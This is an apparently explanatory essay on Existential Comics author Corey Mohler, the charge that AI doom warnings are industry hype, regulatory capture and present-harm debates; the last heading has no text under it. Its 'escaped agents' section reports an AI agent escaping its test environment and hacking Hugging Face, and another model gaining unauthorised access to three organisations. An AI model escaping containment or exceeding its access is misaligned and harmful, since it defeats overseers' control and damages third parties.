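# Corey Mohler of Existential Comics and the charge that AI doom is industry hype

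## What Corey Mohler has said about AI and longtermism

Corey Mohler is a software engineer in Portland, Oregon, who has drawn the philosophy webcomic Existential Comics since December 2013. Its characters are mostly dead philosophers, who argue and play Dungeons & Dragons, and under many strips Mohler adds a short essay explaining the ideas behind the joke. By the end of 2016 the comic had well over a million views a month, according to *Existential Comics* (2016), an interview on the Blog of the American Philosophical Association. In the interview, Mohler described himself as a popularizer of philosophy. He also regularly criticizes capitalism on social media, and the entertainment site Bored Panda has published an article of his tweets on the subject. In May 2018 he called Elon Musk, the head of Tesla and SpaceX, "the villain from Atlas Shrugged", Ayn Rand's novel in praise of industrialists,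 and Musk responded during a SpaceX rocket launch.

Some critics of the technology industry regard doom warnings (public claims that advanced AI may kill or permanently disempower humanity) as a kind of advertising for the companies that build AI. Mohler's politics suggest he might agree, but he has published few remarks on AI, and most are about other questions, chiefly whether machines understand anything and who owns them.

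### The movements in question

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Longtermism, which developed largely within it, is the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority, or the chief one. Longtermists reason that if a thousand trillion people could live in the future, lowering the chance of human extinction by one in a million would save a billion lives in expectation, more than any ordinary charity could hope to save.

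Sums like this one lead longtermists to focus on existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. The Bio(un)ethical podcast episode *David Thorstad*, with a philosopher who thinks longtermists overestimate such risks, uses much the same definition. People can worry about AI catastrophe without being longtermists, since a disaster in the next few decades would kill people who are alive now. Effective altruists also disagree about whether anyone should slow AI down.

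The rationalists are the community around the website LessWrong, where many arguments about AI catastrophe developed. They overlap heavily with effective altruists. Researchers who study AI's dangers have split into two groups that often quarrel. People in AI ethics, as the term is used here, study and campaign against harms AI does now, such as bias, exploitation and surveillance. People in AI safety work on keeping advanced AI under control and preventing catastrophe.

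### The longtermism caption

Mohler numbers his strips but doesn't date them. He publishes one a week, according to a note printed with his *Existential Comics* (2025) in the magazine Philosophy Now, and he wrote under his *500th Comic* that he had started almost ten years earlier. That places comic 485, "A Long Term Birthday Problem", in early 2023.

The caption of the Existential Comics strip, an extra joke printed below it, is the harshest thing he has published about longtermists. He mocks the "incredible coincidence" that they are always "rich white guys" who live off the most exploited people, and who have discovered that the best course for humanity's future is to "continue as is" while giving about 12% of their pay to charity. The figure looks like a dig at the common effective altruist pledge to give away a tenth of one's income.

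In the caption, which does not mention AI, Mohler sarcastically implies that longtermists do well out of the present economic order, that their philosophy requires no change to it, and that this is no coincidence. He is accusing them of self-serving belief, not marketing. A marketer gains when other people believe the message, even if he does not, whereas someone with a self-serving belief can be entirely sincere and gains because the belief does not require him to give up his comforts.

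The timing probably matters, because the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, had collapsed a few months earlier. Future Matters, a newsletter sympathetic to longtermism, described him as having been one of the largest and most prominent supporters of longtermist causes, and its editors condemned the fraud at FTX. Mohler names nobody, but readers in early 2023 would probably have thought of Bankman-Fried.

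As a description of who longtermists are, "always" is a joke, and no evidence comes with it. The argument also fails as a refutation, because a convenient belief can be true. It can fairly lower the weight an outsider gives to longtermists' agreement with each other. Mohler's complaint about charity is more serious. Philosophers call it the institutional critique: effective altruists ask what a donor should do with spare income, and so take for granted the institutions that gave some people spare income in the first place. Defenders answer that the method allows political reform if reform does the most good. Mohler would presumably reply that effective altruists never seem to conclude that it does.

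The complaint does not apply well to AI. Some people who warn of AI doom want governments to halt the most profitable projects in the technology industry, so "continue as is" is a poor summary of their position. The complaint fits better when the person warning of catastrophe keeps building the technology.

Mohler had already been making fun of the moral arithmetic for years. In the caption to "Utilitarian Dictator" (comic 325), somebody proposes banning philosophers who disagree, since "we already have it figured out". Utilitarianism, the theory that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, is the philosophy closest to effective altruism. Mohler's note to an early Existential Comics strip about the Terminator, the killer robot of the films, contains a more considered objection. He describes a character who holds that people would refuse a perfect calculus of happiness,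 even if somebody worked it out, because following it would leave no room for their own wills. He then turns to Simone de Beauvoir, who thought that rebellious spite was not enough and that taking freedom seriously means fighting for the freedom of others.

In that note, Mohler is explaining other people's views. He also warns, in the questions and answers on his site, that the characters in his serious comics "do not represent my views, per se". He adds that he has no formal background in philosophy and tends to sympathise with whatever he read last. The notes are in his own voice. The captions are jokes, some also in his own voice, as the one about longtermists appears to be, and others an extra line for a character, like the one to "Utilitarian Dictator".

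### The Chinese Room and the Terminator

His fullest statement on AI itself accompanies Existential Comics' *Philosophy vs the Terminator*, comic 626, from about the end of 2025. In the caption he points out that captchas, which ask web users to pick out pictures of bridges, also train computers to recognise bridges, so humanity is helping the Terminator get past captchas and hastening "our own demise". The caption is only a joke about doom, but in the note underneath he writes seriously that generative AI is "sort of John Searle's Chinese Room come to life".

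Searle, an American philosopher, published the thought experiment in 1980. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes it, he imagines himself alone in a room while people outside slip Chinese characters under the door. He knows no Chinese, but he follows a program's instructions for manipulating the symbols and sends out strings of characters so apt that the people outside suppose someone in the room speaks Chinese. Searle is doing everything a computer does when it runs a program, yet he understands none of the conversation. He concludes that running a program cannot be enough for understanding. In the standard terms, the man in the room has syntax (rules for handling symbols by their shape) but lacks semantics (a grasp of what the symbols mean).

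Mohler contrasts Searle with Hilary Putnam and the functionalists, who define a mental state by its causes, its interactions with other states and the behaviour it produces. On this view, it makes no difference whether a mind is made of neurons or silicon. A machine that performs all the functions of a mind is a mind, and performing them makes it conscious. The man in Searle's room may not understand Chinese, but he is only one component, and the room as a whole does understand it.

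Mohler leans towards Searle but is fair to the functionalists. He says generative AI has not refuted them, because it does not yet do everything a mind does. Chatbots pass simple Turing tests, in which a questioner tries to tell a machine from a person by its written answers, but "fall apart very quickly under real scrutiny". He attributes this to their lacking what Searle said they would lack. He adds that human minds clearly do something other than guess statistically at what other people might have said.

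By late 2026, the remark about scrutiny no longer describes how models perform. Current models complete long programming jobs and produce research-level mathematics that survives line-by-line checking. They do make mistakes, and a determined questioner could perhaps still tell one from a human being, if only by how much it knows, but they do not fall apart quickly. "Statistical guess" is also an incomplete account of how they work. Developers first train a model to predict human text, then train it further by rewarding correct answers and completed tasks, which pushes it towards what works and away from what people would typically have said.

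Mohler's note says that chatbots fail because they lack understanding, but Searle's story doesn't support this explanation. Searle's room gives perfect answers without understanding, so if he is right, nobody can predict from a lack of understanding that a machine will fail under questioning. Mohler treats understanding as something that shows up in performance, which is closer to Putnam's view than to Searle's. His explanation is also open to challenge when the performance improves, since either the machines have acquired some of the understanding he thought they lacked or the work never required it.

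Either answer is compatible with worrying about AI catastrophe, because the arguments for danger concern what a system does. A Chinese Room connected to a bank's payment system could move the money without the man inside knowing he had robbed anyone. A program that finds and exploits weaknesses in a power grid does the same damage with or without an inner life. Evidence that systems without understanding must stay incompetent at planning, persuasion or hacking would count against the danger, but that is an empirical matter that Searle's argument was never meant to settle. An older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes the argument's target as the idea that computers could understand language, even in principle. Mohler nowhere claims that machines are safe because they do not understand.

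He had drawn a similar distinction long before, in his note to Existential Comics' *Turing Test*, comic 15, where he observes that Turing never claimed the test would show whether a machine was conscious. Existential Comics' *Reverse Turing Test*, comic 497, from the first half of 2023, is lighter. Mohler asked ChatGPT to devise a test of whether a human could pass as a machine, and it asked him for things like his disk space and a list of his active processes. He answered "processes not found, BEEP" and gave the system time as "today". ChatGPT said these answers were consistent with a machine's and that he might well have passed. Mohler's verdict was "stupid computer lol". In a caption from the same period, a machine mentions, "just fyi", that it plans to switch off its "kill humans" limitation and then kill all humans. He evidently finds the robot apocalypse funny, but so do plenty of people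 who take it seriously, so the jokes are poor evidence of how likely he thinks it is.

### Who owns the machines

Mohler's writing about AI and society focuses on ownership. Comic 540, *The Wealth of Dragons*, from around the spring of 2024, stars a dragon based on the economist Adam Smith. In the accompanying note, Mohler defends the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machinery in the early nineteenth century. He thinks they were rational, though people remember them as haters of technology. In his view, they had noticed that something was deeply wrong with a society in which labour-saving machines made labourers poor. He argues that those who did the back-breaking work should have been the happiest to see a machine take it over, but they lost their jobs because "all efficiency gains go to the owners". He says the same thing is happening now with AI.

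That is a claim about distribution, and it doesn't depend on any view about superintelligence. The word "all" is too strong even by the note's own account, since Mohler goes on to credit the same industrial reorganisation with "ever increasing wealth" for society. He could reasonably reply that the wealth reached most workers late, and too late for the Luddites. Labour statistics are needed to establish whether AI is now eliminating jobs, but the technology journalist Brian Merchant shares Mohler's diagnosis. In Bateman and Merchant's *A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (2026), a podcast episode from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Merchant draws on interviews with hundreds of workers whose jobs AI has disrupted, and describes bosses using new technology as leverage to deskill and destabilise them.

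Mohler goes further in "Resident Philosopher for AI Ethics", comic 588, from early 2025. In the strip, an AI company's in-house philosopher shows his employers a chart. The blue part is what they built on existing open-source technology, science and stolen data. The red part, too small to see, is what they created. He tells them the only ethical course is to destroy the company, open-source everything and hand control to the people. *Labor theory of value > subjective theory of value*, a blog post by marco, reproduces the strip and much of its note with approval.

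Mohler and his character agree here, at least about the diagnosis. In the note, Mohler takes up an argument from *The Conquest of Bread* by the anarchist Peter Kropotkin that technological progress belongs more or less to everyone, because each invention rests on the labour of countless earlier people, and the capitalist arrives at the last moment to patent the small final part. Mohler applies this to OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. He says free software such as Linux and the science behind the hardware make up "99.9999%" of the work, a rhetorical figure and not a measurement. In his account, the company then trains its model on billions of hours of other people's writing and art and keeps the proceeds.

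One can accept all of that and still believe that AI may kill everyone. The two positions conflict over the remedy. To a person who fears catastrophe, "open-source everything" means giving a dangerous system to anyone who wants it, with no way to take it back. Mohler's character worries about a few people having control. An AI safety researcher may well share that worry, but would have to weigh it against the danger of nobody having control. Mohler does not address this trade-off in the strip or the note, though a joke about a company philosopher does not need to.

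Mohler comes closest to discussing misinformation and concentrated power in his note to *Intelligent Life of Earth* (Existential Comics 644, spring 2026). He writes that people have talked too much about whether chatbots think like humans and too little about how much humans think like chatbots. He says that most people, himself included, mostly repeat what they have heard, and that things seem truer the more often people hear them. He thinks "some people" have recently spent money buying social media sites because they want "certain things repeated more often". He gives no names, though Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022 is the obvious case. He uses chatbots as a comparison and blames the platforms' owners for the propaganda, rather than accusing chatbots of spreading it.

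He proposes consciousness as the cure, "the one thing we have that machines don't", meaning asking where one's ideas came from and whether one understands them. This is in slight tension with the Terminator note of a few months before. If people mostly repeat things without reflection, and have still accomplished enough to shock visiting aliens, as he says in the caption, then creatures can be very powerful without understanding what they are saying. Mohler does not draw a conclusion about AI from this, but someone on the other side of the argument easily could.

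A later strip, comic 652, also seems to be about AI. A reader shared it on Mastodon, a social network, as "AI vs human (for the philosophically inclined)". PulseAugur's *Existential Comics explores AI's impact on human philosophy*, a machine-written summary on a news aggregator, links it to Jean-Paul Sartre and the nature of consciousness. These descriptions are not enough evidence to draw conclusions from.

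### From these remarks to the charge of hype

A reader could build the charge that doom is hype from Mohler's material: AI companies take what belongs to everyone and sell it, comfortable people arrive at philosophies that suit them, and the machines do not understand a word. The reader might then conclude that when rich men in the industry start talking about extinction, they must be selling something. That conclusion needs a further premise, that frightening the public about a product brings its makers customers, investment or friendly regulation, and Mohler does not argue for that premise in any of these strips. No post of his on the motives behind doom warnings or on the rationalists has turned up, nor has any published reply to him from effective altruists or AI safety researchers. Because he posts so much, this is only weak evidence that none exists.

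Mohler's longtermism caption does not fit perfectly with the charge that AI doom is hype. In it he makes fun of people who have talked themselves into a comfortable belief, and who therefore mean what they say. The charge of hype usually requires that at least some of the people issuing the warnings don't mean them, or keep issuing them for reasons that have little to do with whether they are true.

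## Do warnings of AI catastrophe serve the people who issue them?

In comic 485, Mohler accuses longtermists of believing what suits them. Emily Bender, a linguist, and Alex Hanna, a sociologist who used to work at Google, make the harsher charge that talk of AI catastrophe helps to sell AI. Their book *The AI Con* (2025) begins with a US Senate forum in late 2023, where Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, asked attendees for their "p(doom)", the probability that machines will kill us all. The answers ranged from 0 to 90%.

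Bender and Hanna say that p(doom) numbers come from fantasy because no data support them. They call the language of p(doom) "a ruse" that leaves the public awed by the technology and too distracted to notice the harm it does now. On this view, developers benefit because stories about machines turning on their makers make those makers look powerful, "if not godlike". In KQED's podcast episode *Beyond the AI Hype Machine*, Bender says that "doomerism is another kind of AI hype", because anyone who says a system will kill everybody is also saying that it is very powerful. She thinks boosters and doomers both believe AI is imminent and inevitable, and disagree only about the outcome.

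A warning could benefit the person who gives it in at least three ways. It could advertise their product, lead to rules that only large firms can afford to follow, or make them feel important. Each of these claims needs different evidence, and one can be true of a person without the others.

### Fear as advertising

Bender and Hanna define hype as talking up something that people must buy or invest in early to avoid missing out. A worst-case scenario can do this as effectively as an optimistic one, since a machine powerful enough to end the world could presumably also do routine office work. They also describe how much money was available to anyone who could inspire awe at AI's power. Microsoft announced a $10 billion investment in OpenAI in January 2023, and in the second quarter of 2024 AI companies received $27.1 billion in venture capital, nearly half of the total.

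Evidence that warnings bring in money could include investors who cite them, internal documents that plan them as publicity, or funding that rises after warnings and not just after product launches. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) say there is no evidence that talk of existential risk causes hype or investment. Funding for generative AI did grow almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but they think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT both attracted the investment and made people worry. They are mostly philosophers assessing an argument and did not study investors, so their conclusion doesn't rule out the effect. Uuk also works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about AI risk.

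There is a little evidence that warnings of AI catastrophe have helped the industry. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, has warned about AI for more than twenty years. In February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, tweeted that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up the arrival of human-level AI. Altman said Yudkowsky had helped the AI company DeepMind get funded and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing him, but the story is plausible. Some people who hear that AI could be the most powerful technology in history will conclude that they had better be the ones to build it. If Altman was right, Yudkowsky's warnings attracted founders and early backers, which he very much did not want.

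Advertising is a poor explanation of what most of the industry says, though. If doom sold products, the companies with the most to sell should emphasize the danger, but they mostly play it down. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train AI, told the New Yorker in 2023 that AI works no differently from microwaves. Microsoft's Satya Nadella told WIRED the same year that he was "not at all worried" about the arrival of human-level AI. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, but by November 2023 he was saying he did not think we would all go extinct.

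A cynical explanation for Altman's change is that warnings of doom were useful when OpenAI needed recruits and donors, but became a nuisance once it had customers and regulators. That may be true of Altman, but it does not explain why researchers at Anthropic, which has plenty of customers, were still saying in September 2026 that AI might kill everyone.

### Rules that only large firms can meet

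Regulatory capture occurs when an industry shapes rules to protect its leading firms. According to *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), this happens because an industry has more resources than the general public and a stronger interest in what the rules say. AI is especially prone to capture because the technology changes quickly, companies know far more about it than regulators do, and a few firms hold most of the resources.

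Doom warnings could help large AI companies keep out smaller competitors. Frightened lawmakers demand licences, audits and security measures, and a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars can absorb a $20 million compliance bill that would shut down a startup or a volunteer project. A blogger at wiki.fromjason.xyz calls the rhetoric an "obvious regulatory-capture strategy to kill open source". *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), an academic paper, makes a similar argument that stories about existential risk help to justify leaving control of the technology in a few hands.

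The strongest evidence for the theory comes from May 2023. Altman told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license the most capable AI models. Two weeks later he signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind signed it too. It looked as though the leading firms wanted to keep competitors from catching up. However, Altman also told the senators that he did not want to slow down startups or open-source projects, and Swoboda and colleagues point out that many of the signatories were academics and others with no such commercial interest.

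A better test is how companies respond to proposed regulation. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers take precautions against catastrophe if their models cost over $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them and gave the bill lukewarm support. The governor vetoed it, partly because he thought it might burden the state's AI companies.

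OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 shows that it did not want this set of binding rules about catastrophe applied to itself, a year after its chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked Congress for licensing. That counts against the idea that OpenAI was using fear to get regulation, but it also raises doubts about how much Altman meant what he said. It does not quite refute the capture theory, because the bill left small developers alone and so offered large firms no protection from them. A company bent on capture might have opposed it for that reason.

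The industry's campaign money went mostly the same way. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can spend unlimited sums on American elections), launched in 2025 with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI. It aimed to discourage politicians from regulating AI, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that its backers believe regulation entrenches incumbents, so some of the richest investors in technology make the capture argument themselves, as a reason to have fewer rules.

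This is how industries usually behave. As *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) puts it, a powerful industry facing regulation has an interest in denying risks and delaying action. Swoboda and colleagues mention tobacco and energy companies as examples. If AI companies had wanted to use fear of extinction to bring in regulation, Brockman would hardly have given $25 million to opponents of regulation.

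Anthropic is the exception, and the most interesting case for anyone who suspects regulatory capture. Its staff warn of catastrophe, and it gave $40 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit whose political network wants binding rules for the leading AI companies. Anthropic could also probably cope with those rules better than a smaller rival could. To prove the charge, a critic would need to show that Anthropic backs rules that burden its competitors more than itself.

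The legislation now expected doesn't look like that, at least in outline. Leading the Future lost all three of the competitive races it entered in November 2026, by Gage's count, though its losses are hard to separate from a Democratic landslide. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, also in Transformer, Hashim (2026) expects Congress to pass a law with tough safety standards, mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models. Such a law would bind Anthropic as tightly as any other company, although it might also discourage newcomers from trying to catch up. Hashim also expects AI companies to tone down their opposition to regulation to avoid upsetting the new Congress. If they do, critics will probably say that the companies wanted regulation all along, but a company can stop fighting a law it doesn't want because it expects to lose.

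### Humanity's rescuers

Bender and Hanna suspect that p(doom) appeals to powerful people because it lets them "imagine themselves as heroes out to save humanity". This is the closest of the three charges to Mohler's because it does not require them to be cynical. The Intercept (2022) joked that longtermism would appeal to Elon Musk because anyone helping to get humanity to Mars should receive a "get-out-of-jail-free card" for his other deeds. Marcus (2024), in *How Elon Musk, Sam Altman, and the Silicon Valley elite manipulate the public*, complains of an "often messianic" narrative.

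Amodei is aware of the problem. In a 2024 essay on the benefits of AI, he wrote that he was often put off by people in his field who talk as if they must bring about the future single-handedly, "like a prophet leading their people to salvation". The critic in *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) says that Amodei exempts himself from the criticism of hype and then produces a great deal of it.

Vanity is hard to measure, but the remedy a speaker proposes gives some indication of it. Someone who wants to be the rescuer should favour plans that give him that role. The argument that powerful AI is coming anyway, so careful people like us should build it first, fits that motive well. OpenAI and Anthropic began with roughly this reasoning, and acting on it is also extremely lucrative. A demand that everybody stop, including the careful people, fits that motive less well.

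Even so, people who predict catastrophe get plenty of attention, and someone who has spent twenty years on a warning would find it painful to withdraw it. Skeptics have similar incentives, since exposing a mass delusion would also make someone a hero.

### People who gave something up

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, want to stop all development of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers grow modern AI rather than design it. Developers adjust billions of numbers until the system scores well, and nobody can tell from those numbers what goals the system will have. If it became much smarter than people and had goals nobody intended, they think it would kill us, probably as a side effect of pursuing those goals. They therefore call for an international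 treaty, with monitoring of any collection of more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024.

No leading AI company could carry on its business under that treaty. Bender's remark that doomers consider AI inevitable is also wrong about Yudkowsky and Soares, whose book is a plea not to build it.

Bender and Hanna have a reply. They allow that some people who sell AI "seem to believe their own marketing", but say that what matters is that it sells. A company can exploit a warning that someone else gave sincerely, and Altman's tweet suggests that something like this has happened. But this is a different charge, about how companies use warnings. It gives no reason to doubt Yudkowsky and Soares, who may still be wrong, but not because of their motives.

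Hanna told KQED that many doomers and boosters are the same people. Her example was Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, a scenario that can end in human extinction, who she said works at OpenAI. He had left the company in 2024, and he refused to sign a promise not to criticise it, although he expected to lose his shares as a result. Swoboda and colleagues cite a complaint that year by OpenAI whistleblowers, who alleged that the company used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. OpenAI would have little reason to do this if it profited from such warnings.

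Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies modern AI, left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the risks. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Hinton put the odds of catastrophe at 10% to 20%. He had already made a lot of money from AI and didn't need more fame. It is hard to see his warning as marketing for a company he had just left.

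The warning that spread furthest came from Jacob Coxon, a much less famous person who had spent three years working on training AI models at OpenAI and Anthropic. On 8 September 2026, after resigning from Anthropic, he wrote on X that both companies were racing towards self-improving superintelligence and "gambling with our lives". The post had over 150 million views within two days. Evan Hubinger, who leads an Anthropic team working on alignment (getting AI to do what people intend), publicly agreed and put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. He also said that Anthropic had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems, which a company would be unlikely to say in an advertisement.

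Coxon gave up his Anthropic shares when he left, shortly before the company was due to go public. Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, credits him for that but complains that he was vague. He named no project that should be shut down, published no emails and proposed no law. The journalist Taylor Lorenz accused him of "vagueposting and fomenting fear", which she thought would lead to terrible policy, and Ian Krietzberg of Puck News observed that he had revealed nothing about either company that was not already public.

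These are fair criticisms. Giving up the shares is good evidence that Coxon believes what he says, but neither that nor the size of his audience helps anyone else check his claims. Lichtenberg compares the post with a similar one from Jan Leike, who resigned from OpenAI in 2024. Leike's post drew 6.1 million views, and Lichtenberg suggests that Coxon's timing was better because the public had since turned against data centres.

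### What a motive does to a warning

A self-interested warning can still be true. A locksmith who says your lock is weak would like to sell you a new one, but his motives matter only if you can't examine the lock yourself and have to take his word for it.

How much a warning counts as evidence of danger depends on how likely the speaker would be to give it if there were no danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the chance of a serious danger is 10% before anyone speaks. An executive has a 90% chance of warning if the danger is real and, because he likes the attention and the investment, an 80% chance if it is not. In 1,000 such cases, the danger is real in 100, and he warns in 90 of those. There is no danger in the other 900, and he warns in 720. Of the 810 warnings, 90 are correct, so hearing one should raise the estimated chance of danger from 10% to only about 11%.

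Someone with less to gain might warn with probability 0.2 when there is no danger. She would give 180 false warnings and the same 90 correct ones, so her warning raises the chance to 90 in 270, or about 33%. The general formula, known as Bayes' rule, is:

P(danger | warning) = (p × a) / (p × a + (1 − p) × b)

Here p is the chance of danger before the warning, a is the probability of a warning if the danger is real, and b is the probability of a warning if it is not. For a given p, only the ratio of a to b affects the answer. Suppose a timid employee would speak up 30% of the time if the danger were real and 2% of the time if it were not. Her warning would be much stronger evidence than a warning from either of the others, and would raise the chance of danger to about 63%.

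The executive's warning in this example is nearly worthless as evidence, but it does not lower the chance of danger. Someone who learns that AI executives profit from predicting doom can at most return to what he believed before they spoke. He would be mistaken to conclude that there is probably no danger. Huang's reassurances deserve the same skepticism, since a man who sells AI chips would probably say AI was safe whether or not it was.

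Somebody might also give a false warning through honest error, and giving up shares does nothing to reduce that. Coxon, Hubinger and their colleagues have read much the same arguments and worked in the same few offices. If two witnesses like the woman in the example were fully independent, their warnings together would raise the chance from 10% to about 69%, but if the second is merely repeating the first, the chance stays at the 33% reached after the first warning. Agreement among a hundred researchers is much weaker evidence if they persuaded one another than if they reached the conclusion separately, and outsiders can't easily tell how much persuading went on.

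### The escaped agents

Events that outsiders can investigate are more useful than further opinions. In the summer of 2026, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) escaped its testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) covers the European Commission's inquiries into both companies. In July, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a letter asking the US government to support ways of "deliberately pacing" AI development. Lichtenberg says they signed it after the reported OpenAI escape.

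OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed these incidents themselves, but the risk of fines makes it less likely that the disclosures were more advertising. The European Commission could open formal investigations as early as December 2026, with possible fines of up to 3% of yearly sales, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*. The victims also have their own records of what happened and no reason to exaggerate the intruder's abilities.

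The incidents are a long way from extinction. Breaking into a company's servers does not show that an AI agent could defeat every attempt to stop it, or that it would try to. But Bender and Hanna dismissed the danger as "imaginary scenarios" in a book they finished in late 2024, and since then an AI system has actually escaped from a test and attacked another company.

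## Do warnings of catastrophe distract from present harms?

Even a sincere and correct warning can do damage if it distracts people from something more urgent. Many people in AI ethics think doom warnings distract from present harms, meaning damage that people already attribute to AI, including harm to workers, misinformation and concentration of power.

### The pause letter and the reply

The two sides had their best-known quarrel in March 2023, over the Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). More than 31,000 signatories called on AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The first work the letter cites is "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the biases and environmental costs of language models. Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret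 Mitchell, who wrote the paper, objected to the letter.

Nine days later they replied in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, a research institute that Gebru founded. They wrote that the harms "are real and present" and follow from what people and corporations do when they deploy automated systems. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reproduces their list of pressing dangers: the exploitation of workers and "massive data theft", a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, but thought that fearmongering about "powerful digital minds" overshadowed them. Mitchell, who then worked at Hugging Face, told Reuters that ignoring active harms was "a privilege that some of us don't have".

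The letter also raised these subjects, asking whether we should let machines flood our information channels with propaganda and whether we should automate away all the jobs. But it treated these as decisions that humanity has yet to make, while the reply held that particular companies have already made them and ought to answer for it.

The main argument for starting with present harms is that there is better evidence about them. Writing in Scientific American, Hanna and Bender list wrongful arrests, discrimination in housing and health care, and wage theft by software that manages workers. Victims of these harms can describe what happened to them. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after facial-recognition software wrongly matched him to a shoplifter. He sued, and the city agreed to stop making arrests based on a match alone. Researchers can check whether wrongful arrests then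 fall, and the city can try something else if they don't. Researchers can't test a plan to prevent extinction this way, because if humanity survives, it might have survived without the plan.

### Torres and Crary on longtermism

Émile Torres, a philosopher who once spent several months at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, thinks longtermism gives people a moral excuse to neglect the present. In *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”*, published in Current Affairs, Torres discusses a version of the longtermist calculation by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, in which a tiny reduction in extinction risk can be worth a million lives. Torres imagines Greaves and MacAskill choosing between a button that saves a million living people and one that reduces the risk by this tiny amount. They would have to flip a coin, because both options are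 worth the same by their own calculation.

Most of Torres's examples concern climate change and global poverty. On AI, Torres told Popular Science that longtermists had helped create the problem. Torres said they had promoted superhuman AI as humanity's saviour, billionaires believed them, companies started building it, and "suddenly they're freaking out" about the speed.

The philosopher Alice Crary objects to longtermism's method as well as its conclusions. In *The toxic ideology of longtermism*, she argues that nobody can recognise an injustice by adding up wellbeing from "the point of view of the universe". To understand what is wrong with the treatment of an oppressed group, one has to know the group's history and who profits from its treatment, which a total of wellbeing leaves out. She says longtermism therefore "diverts attention from current misery" and leaves the economic system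 unexamined, which is close to Mohler's point about "continue as is".

Crary also finds a weakness in the work of Toby Ord, a leading longtermist. Ord thinks environmental damage is unlikely to cause extinction directly, but could lead to it by causing political instability. Crary asks why being an indirect cause should make environmental damage any less urgent. It's a good question, since someone who cares only about the total risk of extinction has no reason to discount indirect risks.

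Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) make a similar argument about AI in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*. They think existing systems could worsen other existential risks through their social and political effects. For instance, a country whose citizens cannot agree on basic facts would probably handle a pandemic or a nuclear crisis badly. They don't quantify this effect, and they call their paper a first step. Dori-Hacohen was another researcher who criticised the pause letter after finding her work cited in its footnotes.

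Torres and Crary's objections to longtermism are much weaker against someone who expects a catastrophe within a few decades. About eight billion people are alive now, so a 1% chance of everyone dying means 80 million expected deaths, without counting anyone unborn. Crary might dislike this calculation too, since it is just as abstract, but people don't have to take the point of view of the universe to care about being killed. The argument then depends on whether 1% is a sensible estimate or a made-up number, which a critique of longtermism can't settle.

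### Waiting for proof

People usually learn to manage a technology by making mistakes with it, as when car crashes led governments to require seat belts. The AI safety argument is that this method works only if people survive their mistakes and remain in control. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and others warned in *Managing AI risks in an era of rapid progress* that people may "irreversibly lose control of autonomous AI systems". If that happened, conclusive proof of the danger would come too late to act on.

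Nature, the scientific journal, published an editorial in 2023 urging people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. *Big bang, low bar* is a philosophical reply to it, and the title is more or less the argument: the worse the possible outcome, the less evidence anyone should need before taking it seriously. In the simplest version, a precaution is worth its cost C when

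p × e × L > C

where p is the probability of the disaster, L is the loss and e is the chance that the precaution would prevent it. Suppose a precaution does as much harm as 100,000 deaths, and works one time in ten. Against the loss of eight billion people, it is worth taking if the probability of disaster exceeds one in 8,000.

The threshold is so low that anyone could justify almost any spending by inventing a catastrophe with a large enough loss. The estimate of p therefore needs a basis, and Bender and Hanna are right to ask what it is. The agents that escaped in the summer of 2026 provide some evidence, but not enough to put a number on p. Precautions can also backfire, as Yudkowsky's warnings did if they really encouraged people to found AI companies.

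Some present harms are irreversible too. A city can change its rules about facial recognition, but it can't give a man back the years he spent in prison. Other people can still learn from what happened to him, though, which wouldn't be possible after human extinction.

### What the survey experiments found

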